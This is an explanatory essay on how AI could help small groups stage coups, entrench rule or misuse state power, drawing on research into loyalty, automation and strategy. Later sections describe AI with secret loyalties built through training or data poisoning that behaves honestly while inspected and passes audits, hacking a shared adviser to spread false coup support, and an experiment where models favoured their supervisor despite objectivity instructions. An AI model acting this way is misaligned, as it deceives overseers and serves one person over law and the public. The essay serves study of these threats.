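# Human plans carried out by AI: coups, entrenched rule and state misuse

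## What it means for people to plan and AI to carry out

Governments, armies and police forces depend on the work of very large numbers of people. Artificial intelligence (AI) can already do some of that work, and many researchers expect it to do much more. Some researchers who study AI risk ask whether one person or a small group, with AI doing the work, could overthrow a government, make their own rule very hard to end, or watch and punish a whole population. So far, doing any of these things has required the help of many people.

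A head of government who wants the leaders of an opposition movement watched and then arrested needs other people to carry out the plan. Analysts search the messages, travel records and bank transfers of many people to work out who leads the movement. Technicians keep the cameras, phone taps and databases running. Clerks draw up files and warrant applications and match names to addresses, and police officers make the arrests. Any of them can do the job badly, stall, warn the target or talk to a journalist. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, gives a similar list for dictators (censors, propagandists, police officers, intelligence analysts, bureaucrats) and adds that a dictator can trust none of them.

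AI has gone further with the analysts' work than with the other jobs. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) describes city-wide face-recognition grids, engines that take down social-media posts in real time, and dashboards that are supposed to predict crime. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a surveillance system could infer the most private details of every citizen's life from information that is already widely available. Clerical work may matter as much. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack staff. Cheap AI labour would make it much easier to use those powers fully. The ruler could order a tax audit of every donor to the movement, where today his inspectors might manage a dozen.

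The technicians are harder to do without, since Gunitsky expects AI systems to need a small staff of engineers and data scientists for the foreseeable future. Even when AI does the analysis, the ruler still needs officers to make arrests, unless machines can do the policing too. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Jason Lian, 2026) argues that "seeing is not enforcing", because a regime still relies on coercion, and the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey.

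An AI system that flags opponents can only estimate how likely each person is to be one, so the ruler must still decide how high that likelihood has to be before someone is flagged. Lian's *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* treats this as a choice between two kinds of error, missing real opponents and flagging other people by mistake. As an invented example, suppose a country has 10 million adults and 1,000 of them organise the opposition. With a low threshold, the system finds 900 of the organisers but wrongly flags 1% of everybody else, about 100,000 people. With a high threshold, it wrongly flags only one person in 10,000, about 1,000 in all, but finds just 500 organisers. Better software would improve both lists, but the ruler would still have to choose which one to give the police, because that depends on how much public anger he is willing to risk.

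### Principal, execution and two kinds of planning

The principal, here the ruler, is the person or small group that sets the goal and strategy and gives the orders. Execution is the work of carrying out the plan, such as analysis, administration, surveillance, persuasion, hacking or force. Cooperating people are those whose work the plan needs and who could refuse, delay, leak or defect. When AI does some of this work, the principal needs fewer cooperating people.

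The word "planning" covers two abilities that are often confused. Strategic planning means choosing the goal, the overall course, the timing and the response to opponents. A ruler does this when he decides to act before an election, to charge an opponent with tax fraud because a sedition charge would look political, and to hold off if the head of the army objects. Task planning means breaking an assigned job into steps and revising the steps when they fail. An AI system does this when an official asks it for a file on a suspect and it searches the company register, finds that the suspect's firm is in his wife's name, and repeats the search under hers.

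Even if AI cannot plan a coup, that is little reassurance when a ruler only wants it to carry out his own plan. It is just as easy to overestimate an AI system's political judgment from its time horizon, the length of task it can complete. A long time horizon is good evidence that the system can plan tasks, but weak evidence that it could judge when a general is about to change sides. AI that plans and AI that carries out plans also need different remedies. Limits on who may consult a powerful AI adviser would do little about obedient software already at work in the police and the ministries.

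Lists of dangerous AI uses tend to mix planning with carrying out plans. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports on a January 2026 essay in which Amodei names four technologies that autocracies could turn on their citizens: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and strategic advice from AI. The first three are ways to carry out a plan that somebody already has, while strategic advice can change the plan.

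Two invented scenarios from Davidson and colleagues show the difference. In one, a popular president announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch, demands that they put his directives first with only minimal legal checks, and presses on despite resignations and an outcry in the press. The idea is entirely his. In the other, the head of a national AI project fears what Pentagon officials will do with his technology. His AI adviser comes up with the idea of building every later system so that it secretly serves him, and he approves it.

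Real cases would often fall somewhere between these. A principal who orders an AI to compile a file on one man still decides the strategy, but one who orders it to "make sure I win in the spring" leaves most of the strategy to the AI, even if they believe they are in charge.

### Coup, entrenchment and state misuse

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group, sometimes a very small one. Davidson and colleagues cite the 60 troops who deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967. They also cite a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. With AI, a commander could order armed robots to surround the parliament without anyone else's agreement. A self-coup is a coup by the leader already in office, as when a president unlawfully dissolves the legislature and rules by decree.

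Entrenchment means making a hold on power hard to reverse, whether or not the holder gained it legally. A president who won a fair election would entrench himself by replacing the civil service with AI systems that put his instructions above the law. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Extreme power concentration* gives several reasons why AI could make such a hold last longer than any in history. Strikes and uprisings would lose their force once machines did the economic and military work. AI systems could keep governing by a dictator's values after his death. And a power that dominated the world would have no foreign rival to fear. These reasons all assume AI that can run most of an economy and an army, which no country has, and the last assumes much more.

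State misuse is the use of AI by a government or its agents for repression, illegal surveillance or covert attack. For example, an interior ministry might run face recognition on footage of a lawful protest to punish the people who attended. In that case nobody has seized power, and the government may still leave office on schedule.

One plan can pass through all of these. The ruler with his list of opponents begins with state misuse. If the arrests leave nobody to run against him at the next election, he has entrenched himself, and if he then unlawfully shuts the court that orders his opponents' release, he is well into a self-coup. Davidson and colleagues tell a similar story about a head of state with sole use of a huge AI workforce. His party wins landslides through targeted messaging. He surveils the public, litigates selectively against opponents, and carries out a cyberattack on infrastructure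 that is blamed on a foreign power, which he uses as an excuse for emergency powers. Finally, he dissolves the legislature and meets no serious opposition.

Political scientists use the term backsliding for cases where a leader gradually removes the checks on his power from within the political system. Davidson and colleagues name Venezuela, Hungary and Poland as fairly mature democracies where this has happened. Coups have been rare in mature democracies, so backsliding has more historical precedent there.

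### Who the principals would be

Davidson and colleagues expect the danger to come mostly from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the projects that build the most advanced AI. Heads of state have lawful authority to put AI into ministries, and often formal command of the army. Military officials control weapons. The head of an AI company has no police or troops, but his staff make the systems that others will depend on. He might have those systems built with a secret loyalty, so that they work for him while appearing to serve the institution that uses them.

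Amodei also thinks companies could usurp power. He cites the Gilded Age in the United States and the East India Company as cases where firms captured the state or took on some of its functions, and he worries that powerful AI cannot safely be left wholly to either governments or companies. He runs one of the companies his warning covers, which is a reason to take it seriously and also to ask who would check him.

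States and AI companies can obstruct each other. A company that sets terms on the use of its models is one more party that can refuse to help officials carry out their plans. Early in 2026 the US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not lift its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The label could force defence contractors to keep Anthropic's models out of their Pentagon work. *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, defends the department's right to buy elsewhere but objects to its threat against the company. The essay also raises the question of whom a future workforce of AI soldiers and police would answer to.

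The planners' motives need not be grand. Davidson and colleagues mention personal ambition, ideology, and the belief that a catastrophe will follow unless the right person takes control. They think the likeliest usurper begins by wanting much less than total power, but they make no claim about how common such people are. Their argument therefore shows what AI might make possible, while judging how likely anyone is to try requires looking at the history of coups and repression.

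### The contrast with a takeover by AI

Much of the literature on catastrophic AI risk is about AI systems that outmanoeuvre people and take control themselves. For that to happen, the AI must have a goal that conflicts with human interests and devise a strategy good enough to beat the people who would stop it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards as the conditions for this route. Sienicki and Sienicki write that human misuse "may begin with a system working exactly as intended." When a person supplies the goal and the strategy, the AI needs much less autonomy and may need no strategic competence.

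This is why solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would not remove the danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists a takeover by AI and a takeover by the humans who control it as separate challenges, and rejects the common view that alignment decides everything. An AI system can be aligned to one person, which is what the ruler in the opening case would want.

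Unreliable AI gives limited protection against power grabs. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who seek power may hesitate to use AI that could turn on them, but only if they recognize the risk. Davidson and colleagues point out that a usurper might succeed by unknowingly relying on systems that hide their own aims, then lose power to those systems.

People could also lose their influence over economies and states without anyone planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that firms and governments, each under pressure from competitors, could replace people with AI one decision at a time until economies and states no longer need human participation. A state that had gone far in this direction would be easier for a principal to seize, because it would depend on the cooperation of so few people.

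### Which capabilities decide the danger

One view is that when a person supplies the plan, AI needs only to do its assigned work reliably to be dangerous, because what the planner lacks is people willing to carry the plan out. The danger is greatest when the AI has a singular loyalty, meaning that it openly obeys one person or small group above law and institutions. Amodei, for example, imagines an automated drone army carrying out unlawful orders to which trained humans would be more likely to object.

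Another answer is that AI's skill at strategy matters too. A principal with sole use of an AI that is a better strategist than any human could find a workable plan, or the right moment for it, where he would otherwise have failed. Davidson and colleagues argue for both answers. They are writing about AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, far beyond the systems of April 2025.

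Gunitsky and Lian doubt that the ruler stops depending on people. They think he comes to depend instead on the engineers who keep the systems working and the officers who must still act on what the systems find, and that the danger is greatest where AI can do those jobs too.

Policy depends heavily on which of them is right. If obedient execution is enough, policymakers would need to act when ministries and armies begin replacing their staff, even with systems that have no political skill. If strategy matters more, the main concern is who gets private use of the strongest models. And if the dependence on people only shifts, a few hundred engineers may hold the power to refuse that thousands of clerks and police officers once had, and policy would need to protect their freedom to use it.

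## The view that willing people are the scarce ingredient

Davidson and colleagues argue from every ruler's dependence, including a dictator's, on soldiers, officials and workers. Each group keeps some power even under a regime that gives it no vote. A 2026 Fortune article about autocracies that opened their economies describes the same dependence on party officials and army officers. New businessmen and opposition leaders threaten these insiders' standing, and where the insiders are strong, a dictator who loses their support risks a coup.

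Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's two co-authors, makes the same argument in her profile for 80,000 Hours, so the two works are not independent support for it. She points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Whoever directs such an undertaking has to convince that many people it is at least acceptable, but would not have to if AI systems did the work.

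The comparison somewhat overstates the check. Most people on the Manhattan Project did not know they were helping to build a bomb, so they could not object to it. A ruler has to worry about the people who understand enough of his plan to refuse, and there may be far fewer of them than people who work for him.

### Why institutions would automate

Davidson and colleagues expect AI companies to replace their own researchers first. A company that does so could improve its systems much faster than its rivals, and executives have wide freedom in how they run their firms. Armies face a security dilemma, in which each state arms because it fears the other and so gives the other more to fear. If AI also speeds up weapons research, falling behind even briefly becomes more dangerous. A general who warns that robot soldiers would make a coup easier has no past case to point to, and may struggle to persuade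 leaders who can already see a rival's new weapons.

Ministries, unlike armies, have no rival to keep up with. A government might automate them to improve services or save money, or because its leader wants staff who will not resist him. Automation is therefore easier to refuse in the civil service than in the army, and it would depend more on how far courts and legislatures let the leader go.

A coup may not require a fully automated army. Davidson and colleagues note that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Small forces can win when the rest of the army stays out of the fight, so a few automated battalions might be enough.

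### How one person's orders come to outrank the law

Davidson and colleagues expect pressure to make AI systems follow the law, especially in the army and the government, and they do not expect AI workers to be blindly loyal to leaders by default. They describe three hypothetical cases in which that pressure fails.

Managers at an AI company replace senior engineers with an AI system trained to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers say these would slow the work. The system will then carry out orders that are legal but wrong, including an order to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of AI. This case depends on such an order being legal, and a legislature could make it a crime.

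In the military case, tension with a rival power is rising and officials are buying robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots should obey him as commander-in-chief, which is hard to dispute in principle. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots will therefore sometimes obey him over the law, even though nobody intended to build robots for a coup.

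In the government case, the president from the previous section demands AI that puts his directives first. He completes his plan when a court, under pressure from him, allows the automation to go ahead. Only this leader openly asks for priority over the law. In the company and army cases, the damage comes from a rule that somebody left out, which makes those cases easier to believe and easier to prevent.

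Leaders can want obedient AI systems without planning to seize power. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) reports that during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, defense undersecretary Emil Michael complained of depending on a single provider "who wants to insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation." An official can hold that view in good faith, but if he wins the argument, his successor inherits systems with fewer limits.

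Even well-meaning developers would struggle to specify the right behaviour. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the supreme court may each claim that the law is on their side, and an AI system may know little about that week's events beyond what its operators tell it. Davidson and colleagues note that somebody could feed it false news or train it on false claims. They also worry that if a system follows the letter of the law, a plotter could search for a loophole that no human officer would take seriously. Today's military AI avoids the problem because it only follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for the legality of those instructions. Removing the operators would also remove this legal check, unless somebody builds it into the AI.

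Some experimental evidence suggests that AI models drift towards the interests of whoever they report to. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models from eight companies how much an invented firm should spend on projects such as research and marketing. So and Imas told some models that they reported to the chief executive, and others that they reported to the board or an outside auditor. All the models had instructions to be objective, and all saw that the chief executive would earn a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million.

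When the forecast fell $30,000 short of the target, models reporting to the chief executive cut an extra 8.1% of the project's budget on average, and models reporting to the auditor cut an extra 4.3%. The 3.8-point gap is weak evidence on its own (one-sided p = 0.065). A follow-up test with four of the models found a clearer gap, with an extra cut of 12.2% when the bonus would go to the model's supervisor and 4.2% when it would go to another executive. So and Imas found no such shift when the spending had no effect on the bonus.

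Three of the eight models showed no significant lean towards the chief executive, so the lean is not an inevitable result of how developers build these models. Cutting a research budget is also legal, and often sensible. The experiment supports the claim that some models will favour a superior without being asked to, but it does not show that they would break the law for him.

Davidson and colleagues also note that a leader who installs loyal AI leaves it to whoever comes next. Some leaders may care enough about that to accept limits, as George Washington did when he declined a third term. Automation does not have to weaken the check on power, since a robot that reliably refuses illegal orders might be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. The argument about singular loyalty depends on who decides what the machines must obey, and on whether anyone can inspect that decision before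 the machines replace people.

A plotter would face some uncertainty too. Davidson and colleagues think armies are more likely to deploy AI whose training included no coups than AI built to take part in one. The behaviour of AI without coup training would depend on how its ordinary training carried over to a coup, and unless the plotter could test this in secret, he would not know whether his robots would obey.

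### Why strikes would lose their force

A strike works because somebody needs the strikers' work. If dockers walk out after a coup, food and fuel stop arriving, and the new rulers must bargain or find other dockers. If AI and robots could run the port, the walkout would hurt the rulers much less. Davidson and colleagues extend this to the ruler's own side, since once in power he could replace the people who helped him and would no longer owe them anything.

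80,000 Hours also points out that governments currently have a selfish reason to keep people healthy and reasonably content, because such people work better, pay more tax and rebel less. If most revenue came from a few AI companies, that reason would weaken. Davidson and colleagues compare this to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments funded by oil or minerals to become less answerable to their citizens.

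But a strike loses its force only if machines can do the strikers' jobs when they walk out. A regime whose AI can process tax returns but cannot repair power lines still has to deal with the people who can. Manual work is harder to automate. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and might fall below $1 with mass production, but they add that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every task.

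### The estimate of copies

Davidson and colleagues estimate how large an AI workforce could be by dividing the computing power one company might own by that of a human brain. They measure both in FLOP/s, or basic arithmetic operations per second.

For the company, they use a forecast by the research group Epoch AI, under which the largest AI company in 2030 has the equivalent of 100 million H100s. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and each performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If the company uses 40% of that capacity on average, the total is

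10⁸ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10²², or roughly 10²³ FLOP/s.

Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so 10²³ FLOP/s would be enough to run between 1 million and 10 billion AI copies. AI systems can work all 8,760 hours of the year, against about 1,800 for an average American worker, so those copies could do the work of roughly 5 million to 50 billion people. About 20 million people worldwide do research and development full time.

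The calculation assumes that AI will do as much useful work per operation as a brain does. Nobody knows whether that will be true by 2030. The brain figures are estimates of how much computation the brain performs, not of how efficiently AI software would use the same amount. Davidson and colleagues favour the upper end of the range, or even higher. They think recent progress in AI points to the lower brain figures, and that developers will find ways to run systems with less computation, for instance by sending easy requests to small models. The AI researchers in a survey cited by 80,000 Hours were much more cautious about timing. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI will be able to do every human task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation will be automated by 2116.

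The company would also have to devote all its working chips to running copies, but in practice it would use many of those chips to train new models and serve customers. If the copies thought ten times faster than people, it could run only a tenth as many. The chips would also belong to the company, so a head of state would have to rent or seize them.

Even if these estimates are far off, there could still be enough AI workers for many purposes. Suppose a ruler needs to replace 500,000 officials, analysts and officers. At the low end of the range, he would need a tenth of one company's capacity. If each AI worker needed 100 times more computation than even the high brain figure, the company could supply only 50,000 workers, a tenth of what he needs. The danger to a single state therefore doesn't require billions of copies, but it does require each copy to be able to do a police inspector's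 job, which no amount of computing power guarantees.

### Loyalty against competence

Rulers had trouble with their subordinates long before AI. A capable general can win a war, but he can also better judge when a coup would succeed. An autocrat who chooses people unlikely to betray him therefore often ends up with people who do the job badly, a problem political scientists call the loyalty-competence trade-off. According to the political scientist Scott Gehlbach, the economists Egorov and Sonin wrote the first formal model of it. Gehlbach is working with colleagues on a theory in which the subordinate can try to take the ruler's place.

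In an invented example of this trade-off, a ruler can appoint either a capable interior minister, whose work is worth 10 to him but who has a 10% chance of betraying him, or a mediocre one, whose work is worth 4 and who has a 2% chance. If the loss from betrayal is 50, the capable minister is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and the mediocre one 4 − 1 = 3, so the ruler picks the capable minister. If the loss is 200, the figures become −10 and 0, and he picks the mediocre one.

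In a later model, Egorov and Sonin argue that repression lowers the threat to a ruler but gives him more to lose if he falls, so he comes to care more about loyalty than competence. They connect this to disasters such as Mao's Great Leap Forward, when subordinates who knew better had no chance to stop the decision. An autocrat's fear therefore harms him as well as his victims, and a technology that reduced the harm to him would give him less reason to avoid repression.

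Gunitsky sees two ways AI could let a ruler escape this trade-off. One is monitoring, since software can detect that a local official has started spending more or meeting different people, without relying on informants who have interests of their own. If monitoring cut both ministers' chances of betrayal to a quarter, the capable man would again be the better choice in the example, even at the higher stakes, by 5 to 3.

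Gunitsky describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust that compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to drop it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. The state still needed its officials, which gave them the means to get rid of the system.

The other way out is substitution, where AI does the job and there is no subordinate to watch. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters do not exist, and that nobody can arrest them or search their homes. A software presenter will also never protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did when she walked into a live Russian state television broadcast with an anti-war sign after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Somebody must still run the software, but substitution goes further than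 monitoring because people who know they are being watched can still resist together.

### What a simple model shows

In a toy model of this argument, a plan needs *n* people, and each independently complies with an illustrative probability of 0.95. The chance that all of them comply is 0.95ⁿ, which is 77% for 5 people and 0.6% for 100.

Now suppose the plan works half the time if everyone complies. With 100 people, its overall chance of success is about 0.3%. A brilliant adviser who improved the plan so that it worked 95% of the time if everyone complied would raise the overall chance to only about 0.6%, because somebody would still almost always refuse and the plan would fail. Keeping the original plan but cutting the number of people from 100 to 5 raises the overall chance to 39%, about 130 times what it was.

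Of the two ways out of the loyalty-competence trade-off, monitoring raises each person's chance of complying in this model, while substitution reduces the number of people needed. Monitoring can be powerful by itself. If it raised each person's chance of complying to 99%, there would be a 37% chance that everyone in a group of 100 complied.

The independence assumption is doubtful, because people watch each other, share fears and often wait to see which side is winning. Suppose that on 80% of days everyone is inclined to obey, and each person complies with probability 0.999. On the other 20%, everyone is less willing, and the probability falls to 0.754. Each person still complies 95% of the time overall, but the results change a great deal.

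| People needed | Independent, 95% each | Independent, 99% each | Shared mood, 95% on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 84% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 78% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 72% |

The model also requires everyone to comply. That may be right for a secret plot, which a single leak can ruin, but ordinary repression tolerates more refusal. If a police chief needs only 90 of his 100 officers, and each independently has a 95% chance of complying, he has about a 99% chance of getting enough. Rulers can also replace people who refuse. In 1973, President Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general both resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating him, and the next official in line carried out the dismissal.

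The view that willing people are the scarce ingredient is therefore strongest for secret plans that need many people who decide independently. When people tend to make the same decision, as in the last column, replacing 95 out of 100 adds only 12 percentage points to the ruler's chances. He would gain more by using strategy to choose a day when they are inclined to obey.

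## The view that AI strategy matters too

Picking a day when people are inclined to obey takes strategy. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in his book *Seizing Power* that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting each other, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Tom Davidson told Daniel Filan in the podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that he finds this fairly compelling. On Singh's account, plotters seize radio stations to announce convincingly that senior generals already support them. Some gather the top officers in one room, tell them that everyone there has agreed to the coup, and watch whether anyone objects.

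Suppose an army has ten brigade commanders. Four of them will join a coup if they believe three others have joined. The other six need to believe that four, five, six, seven, eight and nine others have joined, respectively. A rumour that two commanders have joined persuades none of them. If the plotter convinces them all that three have joined, the first four join, which is enough for the fifth commander, then the sixth, and so on until all ten have joined. The commanders are equally reluctant in both cases. A plotter who claimed from the start that all ten had joined might do worse, since one phone call between two commanders would expose him.

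Strategy can therefore achieve some of what replacing people would. Davidson and colleagues list strategic planning, weapons development, persuasion and hacking among the capabilities that would help someone seize power. They expect that one AI project could eventually put far more labour into strategy, hacking and military research than the whole world does today. That forecast depends on the same uncertain comparison between chips and brains as their estimate of the number of AI copies.

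### What an adviser would add

According to Davidson and colleagues, a leader with exclusive access to a highly skilled AI workforce could use it to win elections by large margins, form useful alliances, and dismantle checks on his power while keeping plausible deniability. Suppose a president wants to disable an independent electoral commission. Dismissing its members would cause mass protests. A good adviser might tell him to leave each seat empty as its holder's term expires, until the commission has too few members to meet.

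Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leader might consider a coup only after he asks a superintelligent AI with no safety limits how to achieve his other aims and it recommends seizing power as the best way. The AI would still be acting on his behalf, but he would have contributed little beyond his approval.

An AI adviser could also mislead the people who might resist a coup. In one of their scenarios, most officers in an army consult the same AI system because it is better than its competitors. A few senior officers with clearance to use the most advanced hacking tools break into it and make it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support. Each of the ten commanders would then hear from a source he trusts that the others had joined. If he phoned another commander to check, that commander would seem to confirm it, having heard the same thing. The AI needs little strategic skill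 because the officers come up with the plan, which works because the rest of the army relies on one adviser.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines AI advising a country, a group or one person on geopolitical strategy. He calls this a "virtual Bismarck", after the Prussian statesman who unified Germany. It could improve the use of the other three tools of power he describes (autonomous weapons, surveillance and propaganda) and probably devise methods he has not thought of. He also expects it to make diplomacy, military planning and economic policy much more effective.

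He considers it entirely illegitimate for a democratic government to use mass surveillance or mass propaganda against its own people. He finds autonomous weapons and strategic advice harder to rule out, because democracies could legitimately use both to defend themselves, so he asks for close scrutiny and guardrails. His main fear about these two is that, with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. This fear depends on the machines obeying orders, so it would remain even if the AI gave poor advice.

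Later in 2026 Amodei said that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability raised fears for banks and infrastructure, proved that AI models are now tools of national strategic consequence. His evidence here is the model's skill at hacking, and a model can matter to national strategy without being good at strategy itself.

### How the best systems could end up with a few people

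A brilliant adviser is worth less to a president if his opponents can consult one just as good. Davidson and colleagues therefore worry about exclusive access, where only a few people can use AI capabilities much stronger than anyone else's. They expect this partly because fewer projects will compete at the frontier and fewer people inside each project will control the best systems.

Rising costs are one reason to expect fewer projects. Davidson and colleagues report that the cost of developing the most advanced models grows about 2.5 times a year, which would multiply it by 39 in four years. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year, so groups with less money can often match a leading model a year or two later.

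Research done by AI could turn that delay into a much larger gap. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. If that happened, a rival four months behind would face a gap like the one between GPT-2, released in 2019, and ChatGPT. Nobody can check this forecast until AI does that research. Amodei similarly worries that if each generation of AI helps to design the next, a country that falls behind may be unable to catch up, and that only comparably powerful AI could defend it.

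Governments might also merge the projects. A US congressional commission has called for a Manhattan Project for AI, and officials could justify one as a way to keep dangerous systems from terrorists and rival states. Davidson and colleagues think such a project could gain a lead of many years because it would have no domestic competitors.

Some evidence suggests that control of leading AI models may not become concentrated. In a dataset of the most expensive models, Davidson and colleagues found four groups between 2000 and 2020 and more than twenty since. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the frontier with relatively little computing power. Thieves may copy leading models, and higher profits may attract new firms. Davidson and colleagues judge these reasons weaker overall than those for expecting concentration. The reasons against concentration matter more when a plan takes longer.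 A president who removes checks on his power over ten years would give his opponents time to obtain an equally good AI adviser, while a sudden coup might need a lead of only a few months.

Staff at the leading projects now often use "helpful-only" models, trained to assist without refusing. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to restrict access to these models as they become more dangerous, but a chief executive could demand an exemption on grounds of productivity, or a head of state on grounds of national security. Once AI does the research, the company would no longer need to give human researchers access. Outsiders might not know how good the systems were. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025.

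Restrictions meant to keep AI from terrorists could leave it with a president or a chief executive. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues would restrict military capabilities but share strategic ones widely. If releasing an AI that is strong at strategy to the public would be too disruptive, they would still give auditors, all political parties and foreign governments access to it.

Davidson told Filan it was "a lot less clear" that a head of state could carry out a coup with only exclusive access to AI than with openly loyal AI throughout the army and government. He thought the most obvious use of a private AI adviser would be to ask it how to get loyal systems into those institutions. Without such systems, the leader might need AI that could quickly design new weapons and build them in automated factories. Davidson called this one of the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligence.

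### Secret loyalty

A head of state can say openly that the army's robots should obey him, but a chief executive has no such claim. Amodei notes that AI companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. An executive who wanted control of military AI would have to give it a secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues compare such an AI to a human spy.

The executive could order AI researchers that answer only to him to train the loyalty into the next generation of systems. Someone without his authority might use data poisoning, which means planting doctored examples in the material a model learns from, and Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) treats this as a way for an attacker to create a secret loyalty. (Forethought is the research institute where Davidson works.)

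The first loyal generation would be the hardest to create, because human staff or other AI models might notice and object. After that, the loyal systems would be doing the research and could build the same loyalty into their successors. An army might eventually buy weapons designed by those successors, and its inspectors would be looking for a fault introduced several generations earlier. In Davidson and colleagues' account, one compromised system could in this way affect an entire AI workforce.

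The plan has weak points. Davidson told Filan that an army would probably use hundreds of specialised AI systems to control different equipment, and he did not know whether one company's model could secretly control them all. Military contractors might spot flaws in the designs. A stored copy of the model might also expose the executive if someone used a better test five years later and discovered its secret loyalty.

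Researchers already study trojans, also called backdoors, which make a model behave abnormally when it meets a few rare inputs. A drone with a trojan might shut down whenever it received a particular radio code, but if the army changed its radio equipment, the code might never reach the drone. Davidson and colleagues treat secret loyalty separately because they use the term for an AI that reliably and flexibly serves a hidden principal. A secretly loyal purchasing system would need no code. It could favour suppliers that helped its principal when doing so looked innocent, and buy honestly while an inspector was checking.

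Many designs would lie between these extremes. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises a paper by Kwon and colleagues, distinguishes how widely a loyalty is active from how freely the model chooses what to do. A loyalty can depend on one trigger fixed in advance or on the model's ongoing assessment of its situation, and the model can carry out one planned act or select its own. The versions Lamerton and Roger (2026) built in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* depend on narrow conditions and are far from the flexible kind. The paper by Kwon and colleagues, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, also reports that a commercially deployed model regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, which is worrying even though it takes no planning.

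### How much planning each route demands

Davidson and colleagues do not rank their routes by how much planning each requires of the AI, but their definitions suggest an order. Singular loyalty, where the AI openly obeys one person above the law, requires the least, because that person chooses the goal and when to act, and the AI carries out its assigned jobs. Davidson told Filan that a president with an army of loyal robots would need no brilliant AI strategist, because the strategy would be "quite obvious".

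Exclusive access is harder to benefit from when the principal wants strategic advice, because the AI's plans have to be better than those his opponents can get elsewhere. He can still question a plan, compare several versions or reject one that looks foolish, so the AI can make some mistakes without ruining him.

Flexible secret loyalty requires the most strategic judgment from the AI system. The principal cannot send regular instructions without leaving evidence, so the system must decide for itself when an action would help him, which action to take, and whether the likely gain justifies the risk of exposure. It must also keep its behaviour consistent with its official job. One clumsy attempt could lead investigators to every system with the same loyalty.

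The principal could make this easier by making the important decisions personally. Davidson and colleagues write that once secretly loyal military systems are widely deployed, they could be ordered to stage a coup at any time. Robots that only waited for that order would have to hide their loyalty, but the principal would choose when to act.

Much of the planning could also take place before deployment. Davidson told Filan that he expects secret loyalties to become feasible earlier than AI that schemes for its own ends. A company could have a million capable AIs work out how a secretly loyal model should pass every test, and then train the model to do so, whereas a scheming AI would have to work this out alone. The deployed model would then need less skill, but the company would need excellent planners.

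The ranking may also be relevant to timing. In the same interview, Davidson said he expected strategic planning to improve later than coding and mathematics. Developers can automatically score millions of coding attempts by checking whether the program runs, but the results of a political plan are slow to appear and hard to trace to one decision. If he is right, singular loyalty could become dangerous well before AI strategists do.

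### Whether strategists were ever scarce

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that AI strategy would make much difference, because ambitious people have usually had capable human strategists. Plotters have long carried out successful coups without AI advice, and Singh's explanation of how coups succeed is already available in a published book. Presidents already employ pollsters, lawyers and generals.

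Venezuela's history gives only partial support to the view that AI strategy matters. Hugo Chávez went to prison after leading a failed coup in 1992, then won the presidency in an election in 1998 and went on to weaken the checks on his power. His second approach worked without any AI, which supports sceptics of this view. But he was ambitious both times and the change of method mattered, so better advice in 1992 might have kept him out of prison. Venezuela's politics had also changed in those six years, however.

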